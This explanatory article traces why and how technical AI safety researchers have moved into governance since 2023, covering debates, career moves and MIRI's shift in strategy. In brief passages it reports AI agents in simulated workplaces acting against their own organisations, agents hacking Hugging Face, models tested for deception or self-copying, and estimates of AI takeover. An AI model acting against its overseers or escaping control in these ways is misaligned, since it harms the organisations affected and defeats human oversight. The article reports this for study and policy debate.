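# Technical AI safety researchers moving into governance since 2023

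## Where did the advice to leave technical research come from?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. Most people who took it up early treated it as a research problem. Technical AI safety research is research on AI systems themselves that aims to make them safe. Much of it concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that steer how people build and use AI, and the work of shaping them. From late 2022, some members of the technical field began to argue that too many of their colleagues were doing technical research and too few were doing governance or related work.

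### Two kinds of work and four destinations

*AI safety technical research*, a career guide from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places the technical work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models, which involves a lot of programming. Some test whether a model can deceive or manipulate people. Others do interpretability research, which tries to explain in human terms why a model does what it does, or design controls meant to prevent harm even if the model itself is unsafe. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that nobody has built yet. They try to state properties that a safe algorithm would have, and often spend their days proving theorems. Both kinds of researcher work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2022 around 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from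 AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future).

Governance work is less uniform, and someone who "goes into governance" may end up in any of four quite different places.

One option is a governance team inside an AI company. Its staff study how AI should be regulated and write the company's own rules, such as "responsible scaling policies", which tie the release of stronger models to safety measures. The job notice *DeepMind is hiring Long-term Strategy & Governance researchers* described a team that maps AI's risks and recommends norms and institutions. The attraction is access to the models and to the people the rules will bind. The drawbacks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), are that most jobs at these companies speed up the development of powerful AI and that salaries and colleagues can make it harder to think clearly about the danger.

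The second destination is government, where officials and legislative staff draft rules, negotiate them with other agencies and enforce them. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, implementation often limits progress more than a lack of good ideas does. But many posts are partisan, most federal ones require citizenship, and a harmful law is much harder to undo than a misguided think-tank report.

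The third, policy research, happens mostly in think tanks and nonprofits, where people work out which rules would reduce the risk and whether anyone could pass and enforce them. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* gives the example of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, whose researchers started working on AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers cared, and later testified to Congress about them. Several experts warned 80,000 Hours that much governance research may turn out to be useless, and that it is hard to tell afterwards which parts were.

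Advocates try to persuade officials or the public by meeting lawmakers, building coalitions, organising phone campaigns and writing for newspapers. They need to know who makes a decision and whom that person listens to, which researchers can often ignore. One expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* said, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages."

Technical people can move into governance without abandoning their technical skills. *AI governance needs technical work* (2022) made this point to readers who thought they had to choose between alignment research and non-technical policy. The option in between is usually called technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* defines as technical analysis and tools that support effective governance. For example, someone might design tests for dangerous capabilities at a company, a government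 institute or a think tank.

### The proposal of November 2022

On 5 November 2022, Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers post their work. They wrote that a few months earlier they had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but they had since changed their minds. They estimated that roughly 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and proposed that 50% should be, with the rest "buying time", which meant doing work to delay dangerous AI so that safety research has longer to succeed. In a field of 300, about 90 people would have to change what they did.

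The authors stated the assumptions behind their proposal. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, in 5 to 15 years. They also thought that alignment was hard and that current approaches were unlikely to succeed. Extra time is much less useful to anyone who expects alignment to be easy.

Their first reason was that delaying AGI by a year gives everyone in the field another year to work, while staying in technical research adds only one person's work. The second was that the extra time can come when it is most useful. If a test reveals that a nearly finished system is dangerous and its developer holds it back, the extra months come at the end of development, when the field is largest, knows most about how the final systems work, and may have AI assistants to help. They thought it plausible that a year of research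 with such assistants would be worth five to ten years of research in 2022. Extra time also helps with work that people have to do in sequence, which hiring more researchers doesn't speed up.

The third reason was comparative advantage. Larsen and colleagues believed that alignment research is extremely heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce most of the value. They found it plausible that the best researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. They thought talent for buying time was more evenly spread, so a median researcher could do more good by giving the best researchers more time. They therefore advised people with a promising approach to the core problem to continue, and most wanted to redirect those who had tried for a while, sometimes for years, without promising ideas.

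The evidence for this is thin. The authors drew a rough graph of the two distributions but offered no data. They also conceded that among the top tenth of junior researchers it is extremely hard to tell who will turn out exceptional, which makes the sorting less reliable than it sounds. The claim about buying time may be wrong too. Emrik, a commenter, objected that buying time depends on social influence, which tends to be concentrated in very few people.

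The fourth reason was side benefits. Companies that take the risk seriously might coordinate more, accept more burdensome safety measures, move some of their own staff onto alignment, and refrain from releasing a dangerous system.

The post with "instead of technical research" in its title still recommended a surprising amount of technical research. It praised a project led by Beth Barnes to build tests that show when a model might be dangerous. It also called for papers that turn theoretical worries into experiments, such as one showing that an AI agent can appear to learn one goal while actually learning another. This work counted as "buying time" because it was meant to convince people at AI companies and in machine learning generally that alignment is difficult, on the theory that companies slow down when they are worried and have concrete steps to take. A week later, *Ways to buy time*,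 a follow-up by the same writers, listed seven kinds of intervention, all aimed at companies and researchers. They included direct outreach to researchers, demonstrations of alignment failures, joint events and company safety standards.

The 2022 post hardly discussed government. Its authors admitted having little experience of the governance community and even less of thinking about interventions that involve the state. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, complained that they seemed to have reinvented AI governance under another name without finding out what people in the field already thought. The post is therefore a source for the advice to do less direct alignment research, but a much weaker one for the advice to work in policy.

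### How much delay is worth one researcher?

A simple calculation shows why the multiplier persuaded people. Suppose there are 300 equally good researchers and dangerous AI is five years away. A researcher who stays in research contributes five researcher-years. A delay of *D* years gives the field 300 × *D* researcher-years, which equals five when *D* is 5/300 of a year, or about six days. On these assumptions, the researcher should switch if five years of outreach, testing or persuasion can be expected to delay dangerous AI by more than six days.

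The advice to leave technical research is selective because unequal talent lowers the bar for leaving for most researchers and raises it for a few. If ten of the 300 are each worth fifty ordinary researchers, an ordinary researcher needs to cause a delay of only a little over two days, while one of the ten would have to cause a delay of nearly four months.

Their own estimate of what people could achieve was fairly modest. In a footnote, they estimated that each hour a researcher spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. With 300 researchers, that is a delay of 18 seconds to a minute per hour of effort.

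But by the same calculation, anyone whose outreach hastens AI by six days has destroyed as much as a researcher produces in five years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was a real danger. He wrote that telling people how powerful AGI will be seems mostly to make them want to help build it. He also had objections about what a turn to persuasion would do to the field's culture. Larsen thought the strongest argument against the proposal was that slowing the more careful companies might let a less careful one reach AGI first.

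The strongest challenge to the multiplier itself came the next morning, in a comment on Akash Wasil's copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to direct their money and careers to where they do most good. The commenter, Linch, pointed out that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers but perhaps 30,000 people advancing AI capabilities. On a naive estimate, slowing the second group is therefore about 100 times harder than adding to the work of the first, so a person would need to be 100 times better at buying time than at research for the switch to be worthwhile. Another commenter, Max Clarke, thought the numbers at the frontier were more like 30 and 3,000, which gives the same ratio.

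The six-day example explains the factor of 100. If capabilities progress is proportional to headcount, removing one person out of 30,000 for five years delays AI by about an hour and a half. Six days is 100 times as long, so a researcher who spends five years persuading individual engineers to quit would have to succeed with a hundred of them to cause the same delay.

Emrik answered that the number of people on the other side doesn't affect the comparison, since their progress reduces the chances of both alignment research and buying time. By Emrik's calculation, an average worker among 300 does 0.3% of the research, so they would need to save only 0.3% of the time to do as much good. Linch replied that the two activities meet very different resistance. Companies would willingly use a cheap alignment method that they could install like ordinary software. Asking them to wait goes against what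 they want, and it gets harder as more people have a stake in AGI. Emrik called these fair points, and Linch's argument does seem stronger, because the 0.3% figure correctly states how much delay is needed but gives no reason to think one person can achieve it.

Linch's objection applies most strongly to persuading people one at a time. A rule that binds every developer would hold back all 30,000 at once, but it would also take many people to win. If fifty researchers spent the five years on it, the rule would have to delay dangerous AI by about ten months to make up for the research they gave up. That would be difficult, but a government could conceivably do it. A commenter called Mau made roughly this case under the original post, arguing that readers were overlooking state action because they knew governments mainly from the news, and that the United States was plainly powerful enough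 to deserve serious study.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a different lesson in his reply to *Ways to buy time*. He expected about half of the listed ideas to do harm if many people tried them. He had asked at least 19 people to argue for working on alignment, and only two gave an argument he did not find clearly flawed. He thought the other half of the ideas were excellent, and that the best way to pursue them was to join the safety and governance teams at AI companies, which were already doing so.

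### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, twenty-five days after the post appeared. Over the following months AI became an ordinary subject of political debate, and arguments about extinction that had mostly appeared on forums spread to newspapers and parliaments. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

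The statement fit poorly with the 2022 theory. Larsen and colleagues had expected to gain time from companies that were worried and had concrete steps to take. The heads of the leading companies had now publicly declared their worry, but they kept building larger models. Either the companies still lacked concrete steps or worry influenced them less than the group had hoped. Both possibilities made rules from outside the companies look more important. Wasil had already started working on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety in March 2023, as he recounts in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*.

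Meanwhile, governments were becoming more active. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, lists policy events from 2023 including the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI in May, China's interim measures for generative AI services in July, a US executive order in October, the first international AI Safety Summit in November and political agreement on the European Union's AI Act in December. Around the November summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models. Britain renamed its institute, AISI, the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

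A year earlier, a technical researcher who wanted to work on AI risk in government would have struggled to find a job that used their technical skills. The institutes needed people who could examine a model and judge what it could do. In December 2023 Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to become a research director at AISI, a decision he describes in *Reflections on AISI*.

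## Why do proponents say that governance is the bottleneck?

By early 2024 technical researchers could find suitable work in government. The people who urged them to move mostly argued that AI safety had a bottleneck. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage most limits progress, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. People who saw a bottleneck in AI safety disagreed about what was scarce and where people should go to supply it.

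### What competition does to safety

David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who had initiated the May 2023 statement on extinction, gave the economic part of the case in a December 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, while he was helping to set up AISI. He argued that safety is expensive and that keeping humans involved in decisions will become especially expensive. An AI system working on its own successor might take the next step in milliseconds, while an organisation needs weeks to discuss the system's results and decide what to do. A developer that insists on this discussion falls behind competitors that skip it.

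Safety is also a common good, so nobody has enough reason to pay for it. Krueger imagined a system that earns its developer a billion dollars and has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people, that chance amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. But the developer gets all the money and bears only a one in a million chance of dying, a risk that many people would accept for far less.

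He also did not think that alignment would solve the problem. If AI systems faithfully serve their users, it will be as if everybody woke up a thousand times smarter and began exploiting flaws in laws and norms that nobody had been clever enough to exploit before. If the systems serve their developers, it will be as if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, woke up a million times smarter, which would concentrate power to an extreme degree.

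Krueger also described a "ditch of danger". Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful long before it becomes trustworthy, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge. Partial progress can therefore increase the danger. Enough progress would get developers out of the ditch, so this doesn't show that people should stop working on alignment. It does suggest that something other than the developers' own judgement has to restrain deployment until then.

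In the talk, Krueger asked for much more technical work that supports governance. He was later more critical of technical research. In interviews that Henri Mattila published as *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* in 2026, he said that safety testing gives false assurance, and that alignment, testing and interpretability could take decades to solve. He wants governments to get rid of advanced AI chips and the largest data centres, and to use the time to settle the technical and social questions. His nonprofit, Evitable, aims, in Krueger's words, "to inform and organize the public". He does not advise other researchers to change careers in any of these statements, and the kind of halt he describes would leave them plenty of technical work.

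In April 2024, in a Slack discussion about people who had left OpenAI, Akash Wasil wrote that it was a good time for staff at AI companies to consider quitting for government or policy work. He thought company governance teams could achieve less, because their colleagues had already thought a lot about AGI and competition dominated what the companies did. He saw governments as still unsure what to do, and thought someone who understood the technology could explain specific threats to national security officials and help shape policy.

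Wasil wanted everyone on a company's governance team, and many technical researchers, to spend at least two hours thinking about their alternatives, though he did not want everyone to leave. When a commenter worried that companies would lose their safety-minded staff, he answered that on the margin more should leave, and that higher pay and lighter bureaucracy would probably keep too many of them at the companies.

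Many company employees have since endorsed the premise about competition. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) wrote that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. Employees may prefer to blame competition rather than their own choices, but they are also well placed to see its effects.

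In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) accepted that chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and rivals, but rejected this as a justification for racing. He told researchers that safety efforts inside the companies were not slowing the race enough, and that those who put safety first should leave. Wasil pointed researchers towards government, but Bengio, who doubts that sufficient regulation will come in time, was recruiting for LawZero and similar organisations. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation (*Introducing LawZero*), in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design.

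He does want governments to act. Five days after his letter, the Canadian news site BetaKit ran *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, by Trevor Nichols (2026). But someone could follow the letter's advice by leaving an AI company and continuing the same kind of technical research elsewhere.

### Would aligned AI be enough?

In 2025 Stephen Casper, a technical safety researcher, argued that aligning AI with its operators is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have practically solved the technical problem of making reactors produce energy and bombs destroy cities reliably, but the world remains in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons.

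Casper expects powerful AI to spread, as earlier technologies did, until some of its developers are malicious or reckless. Safety would then be an endless struggle, and better alignment might even make misuse more harmful. He wants the field to prioritize building government capacity, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied that practically every colleague he could think of already agreed that alignment was not sufficient. He still thought it was necessary, and objected that Casper wrote as if the two kinds of work were zero-sum. In Byrnes's view, humanity must either never build superintelligence or work out adequate safety practices and get the relevant people to follow them. He compared this to research on dangerous viruses, where one group should invent good containment and make it cheap, another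 should press laboratories to use it, and a third should argue against doing the riskiest research.

Technical research and governance work support each other, but one person can't do both full-time. Suppose there is a 50% chance that researchers find adequate practices and a 10% chance that everyone who matters then follows them. The chance of success is 5%. Adding ten percentage points to the first figure raises the chance of success to 6%, while adding ten points to the second raises it to 10%. If the starting figures were reversed, research would be the better choice, and if both were 10%, the two choices would be equally good. So two people can accept Byrnes's whole picture and still disagree about careers, because they disagree about which figure is lower or which one they could raise more.

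In the comments, Casper said it was more likely than not that people were already good enough at alignment. Byrnes called the view coherent but strongly disagreed, because he expects future systems to be much harder to align than current ones. Another commenter doubted that the institutional struggle would last forever, arguing that people who had much smarter AI under control could use it to solve most of their coordination problems. That may be true, but they would first have to get such AI under control, and whoever controlled it would have to want those problems solved.

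### Segerie's case for political will

In the most detailed version of the argument, adoption has the low figure. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that AI safety mainly lacks political will, meaning decision-makers' readiness to act on a risk, even at some cost. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does the kind of work he recommends, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

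Segerie first argues that companies and governments don't use the safeguards they already know about. SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, gives its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every best practice its rivals already use would score 59%. The American government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, a fairly cheap protection against engineered pandemics, but screening is still not mandatory. Segerie also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who once thought that fixing misalignment would take a brilliant insight. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 measures, none of which seem very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of these measures companies will carry out.

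The SaferAI scores only partly support this. Copying existing practice would add 24 points and still leave 41 missing. Some of those 41 may depend on measures that researchers know about but no company has adopted, and others may need more research.

Segerie's second piece of evidence is policymakers' lack of awareness. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. About 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He counts only about three who have gone much further, and mentions senators who have introduced bills. When his team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, only one contained the word "takeover" and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned risks to humanity's existence. After a commenter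 pointed it out, he added to the post that about 7% raised the broader worry about losing control of AI.

To show what political will might achieve, he cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. In what Greenblatt calls Plan D, roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place, and Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 45%. In Plan A, countries reach a strong international agreement, enforce it and slow development down. Greenblatt first put the risk under Plan A at about 7%, and later at about 19%. The estimated benefit of moving from Plan D to Plan A therefore fell from 38 percentage points to 26, or by nearly a third. These figures are one forecaster's judgements of quantities that nobody has a way to measure.

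With the newer figures, advocates who raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would reduce the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a point. Technical researchers could do as much good by lowering the risk under Plan D from 45% to about 44.7%. The estimates don't show which would take fewer people. Part of the benefit of Plan A comes from giving researchers time to get their safety work applied, so that part depends on there being good work to apply.

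Segerie thinks the AI safety field does too little persuading. He relies on a 2025 estimate by Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time posts in research on US AI governance and 55.75 in advocacy, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate. Segerie would like a ratio closer to one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. He thinks the field gives status to research but not to changing minds, and that funders treat a second group with the same message as redundant. But in his experience, politicians often act only after hearing the same thing from several independent people.

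Segerie's summary applies the ratio to "US AI safety", but Green-Lowe counted only governance staff. About 73 people would have to move from governance research to advocacy to reach one advocate per researcher, and about 138 to reach three. Neither change would require anyone to leave alignment research. Green-Lowe said he had no complaints about technical research. He also expected companies to adopt most good technical safety ideas soon after someone invents them, which is hard to reconcile with Segerie's first piece of evidence.

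Segerie wants more people overall, and he says people with technical backgrounds often do very well in advocacy. But his proposal is quite different from Wasil's. Someone who left an AI company to write policy papers, much as Wasil suggested, would be joining the side that Segerie considers overstaffed.

### Are technical researchers the people to supply it?

A shortage of political will doesn't by itself show that technical researchers should address it. Funders could instead hire people who already know how to lobby. A commenter who discussed the matter with Green-Lowe noted that money moves easily between research and advocacy, but few people have the talents for both.

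A commenter on *I see no meaningful path to impact on safety* had the impression that technical people had done most of the public advocacy that made a difference, citing Bengio, Hinton, Dan Hendrycks and Ian Hogarth. These examples don't generalise very well. Politicians listen to Hinton and Bengio because they helped to invent modern AI, a credential that ordinary alignment researchers lack, and Hogarth is a technology investor.

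Anton Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that experts have also lost some of the advantage they had in 2023, when politicians wanted somebody to explain an unfamiliar technology. Now politicians know the main arguments, or believe they do, and anyone who wants them to act needs allies and political capital. This is in tension with Segerie's claim that most policymakers have never had the conversation. The two may have different officials in mind, since Segerie works mainly with European and international bodies and says he knows less about the United States. If Leicht is right, knowing how models work helps less in politics than it did when Wasil gave his advice.

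Better information may not be enough. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends a second approach, which is to accept governments' current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risk while also serving another political goal. This requires a good understanding of what politicians want, which few people gain from technical AI work.

But technical researchers can affect political will without becoming advocates. Segerie uses a paper on agentic misalignment in all his presentations to policymakers. In the paper, AI agents in simulated workplaces acted against the organisations they worked for, and he considers it the best demonstration that leading models could be dangerous. He concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model and the company's subsequent White House meeting may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil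 society groups combined. In his meetings, though, officials were concerned only about cyberattacks, and some asked whether it was all hype.

Governments that wanted to act would also need technical help. According to *Pacing the Frontier*, the world lacks both the technical and the governance tools to slow the leading companies down together. But Segerie is less concerned and thinks basic verification methods are already good enough to start with. If the signatories are right, political will is not the only thing missing, and there is a strong case for the technical work in support of governance that Krueger originally requested.

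### Is alignment research too slow?

The argument also depends on how well alignment research is going, and by early 2026 some researchers had become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The optimists argued mainly that models trained on human writing pick up a fairly good understanding of human values, and that developers can learn from failures without having to succeed at the first attempt, because each generation is only somewhat better than the last.

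Others thought the hard part was still to come. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), his colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Pessimists can also point to incidents from the past few months, including the one Benton mentions, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

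Garriga-Alonso left technical research after becoming optimistic about alignment. An extra technical researcher matters most when the problem is hard but people might still solve it. They add little if alignment is easy, because the field will succeed anyway, or if it takes decades that nobody has, because the field will run out of time. This explains how Casper, who thinks alignment techniques are probably good enough, and Krueger, who thinks they may be decades away, can both look to governance. Richard Ngo, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, objects to the pessimistic version. He thinks it unreasonable to call technical progress on alignment hopeless, since people have often dramatically underestimated the growth of scientific knowledge.

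Optimism about making AI safe weakens the case for a long halt more than the case for regulation, because companies might not solve the problem even if they could. According to Transformer, AI professor Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

### What happens when AI does the research?

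Segerie expects his argument to become stronger over time. He thinks AI will clearly speed up technical safety research and some governance work, but won't by default speed up agreement between people. As research becomes easier, human persuasion would become the scarcer input. The claim about research looks sound, since *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Segerie offers little support for the claim about agreement beyond his observation that people ignore good forecasts.

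People will also need a way to tell whether an AI system's alignment research is sound before they rely on it. Greenblatt told Transformer that methods of using AI to help oversee AI had worked better than he expected, but that a lot starts to break once models are far beyond human ability. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Yair Halberstadt, 2026) describes a current dispute over today's alignment methods. Some people think these methods won't work on superintelligence and merely help companies release models sooner. Others think they will at least let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced, which can then speed up alignment research. If the second group is right, the automation that Segerie counts on depends on alignment work that people are doing now, and the years just before it arrives are a bad time to leave that work.

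Automation also leaves less time for persuasion, which is slow. Segerie cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the best methods studied, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates must repeat themselves for a long time, and so should start at once. Experienced advocates could do so, but a researcher who needs two years to become good at politics might be ready only after governments and companies have made the most important decisions.

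## Who has moved, how many, and what work do they do?

Akash Wasil, who encouraged staff at AI companies to consider government and policy work, did not come from technical research. Before working on AI, he studied technology and mental health as a PhD student at the University of Pennsylvania. Several well-known technical researchers made the move he recommended, or a similar one, and two of them are now back at technical research organisations.

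### Two researchers at one institute

Geoffrey Irving, who had led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind, left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and started work there in April 2024. *Why I joined AISI* gives two main reasons. First, every existing approach to technical safety still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and safety progress was slow compared with progress in AI. Second, all safety work was short of people, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. Irving asked many people about the decision, and all but one thought AISI was the better choice.

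Irving also had a more personal reason for moving. Safety work at an AI company speeds up AI progress too, and although he thought the benefits were often worth it, he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". He wrote that it would be bad if all technical safety researchers worked close to policy, but that on the margin more of them should.

At first he worked mainly on safety cases, which present the argument and evidence that an AI system is safe. He also advised on policy, and in his first few days he checked the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. According to *Reflections on AISI*, specialised technical work fell from about 80% of his technical advising to about 20% as he spread his time across most of the institute's research teams.

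Irving first saw the move as setting technical safety research aside, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to fit better inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take". Some research does need full access to the strongest models, but he came to believe that company safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations can try others. He remains enthusiastic about government.

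In 2026 he announced that he was leaving AISI for family reasons, though he would continue to advise it. AISI had recruited him about two years earlier from a company where he was a senior researcher. His new technical nonprofit, Resolution, works on aligning superintelligence. Two members of AISI's alignment team are among the founders, and more of the team's researchers are joining.

David Krueger was on AISI's founding team and came to a much less favourable view of it. He had worked on AI safety as an academic for about a decade and told Mattila he had hoped for a stronger government reaction to the 2023 statement on extinction. He left in early 2024, after about six months, because he could not continue his public outreach from inside government and because the institute mostly did technical research and safety testing, which he considered inadequate. He later founded his advocacy group,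 Evitable.

Irving and Krueger both think technical safety is progressing too slowly, but they disagree about what happens when a government tests models with imperfect methods. Irving says he has seen many cases of technical research informing important policy choices, although much of this happened in private, so outsiders can't check it. Krueger expects the tests to give people false reassurance and then fail. Either could be right about a particular test, depending on whether officials treat a pass as proof of safety.

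### Christiano, Larsen and Segerie

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit known for theoretical work. The American government named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024, according to Akin's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). NIST's *Paul Christiano* describes his job as designing and running tests of leading models, especially for abilities that matter to national security, and advising on how to reduce the risks.

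In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the time he was a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which had been the core of his original job. By November, when Patel interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* (2026), he was head of the Alignment Research Center again.

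In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 15% risk of catastrophic loss of control within three years. He thinks reducing this risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, and others recommend government work for a similar reason. But he also thinks AI companies can do a lot by themselves, including slowing down when necessary, so he chose to oversee one of them, while Wasil and Bengio were advising people to leave.

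Thomas Larsen studied alignment at MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and then did technical research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2023, a few months after co-writing the post about buying time, he followed its advice and left to help found the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US government for AI safety rules. The MATS page *Thomas Larsen* lists him as a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, where he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop.

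Charbel-Raphaël Segerie moved more gradually. He studied engineering and machine learning, worked on brain imaging as a research intern and was briefly chief technology officer of a startup. *CV Segerie 2026* then lists two years running the AI safety unit of a French organisation, where he taught university courses and supervised student research. He co-founded CeSIA in 2024 and still heads it, with a team of seven.

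Segerie started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI signed by more than 200 prominent people, including 12 Nobel laureates. He has contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but he has kept publishing technical papers, including one in 2025 on detecting misuse of AI models. Before CeSIA, he had done more teaching than full-time alignment research, so he is a weaker example of a researcher leaving the field than Irving or Krueger.

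### An institute changes its strategy

MIRI moved into governance as an organisation, having changed direction once before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment in about 2003. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the research programme MIRI had started in 2017 had "largely failed".

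In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its policy goal is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better.

MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and was surprised by how well people outside the field received its warnings. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI still said its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it chose them because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

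Lisa Thiergart, also at the institute, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run lay in research. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and expected MIRI to achieve more by influencing companies than by seeking major regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter thought MIRI had given up on alignment too easily. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to the problem, many of them from similar starting points, so their failure was weak evidence that others would fail. This is a fair objection to despair about solving alignment, but it does less to answer MIRI's worry about time, since nobody can plan when a conceptual breakthrough will happen.

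MIRI's new Technical Governance Team does some of what Thiergart wanted. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favours building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI across borders, and later using it for a coordinated halt. In November 2025 the team published a full draft of an agreement for such a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop dangerous research through legal bans backed by several kinds of verification. The team has since examined possible weak points, including whether a developer could evade the rules by secretly training a model across many separate sites.

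The communications staff worked mainly on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, according to MIRI (2025). The institute has produced a good deal since it changed strategy, but remains far from the agreement it wants. When the draft agreement appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues (2026) believed it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not yet exist.

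### What technical people do in governance

Some of these jobs involve the same research that people do at AI companies, while others involve no research. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* sorts the technical work by what it makes possible, such as assessing AI systems, verifying claims about them or keeping them secure, and by whether it concerns data, computing power, models or deployment. Officials and advocates also need technical knowledge for tasks that few people would call technical work. The last column of the table below shows which jobs still count as technical AI safety research because they involve studying AI systems themselves.

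| Work | Example | Technical AI safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, or copy itself to outside computers | Yes |
| Oversight of computing power | Designing ways to track AI chips or check what a data centre is doing | Usually no, because it studies hardware |
| Information security | Stopping thieves from copying a model | Usually no, except where the threat is the model itself |
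| Forecasting | Estimating how fast AI will improve and what might follow | No, though it is often technical research of another kind |
| Drafting rules | Choosing how much computing power a model must use before a rule applies to it | No |
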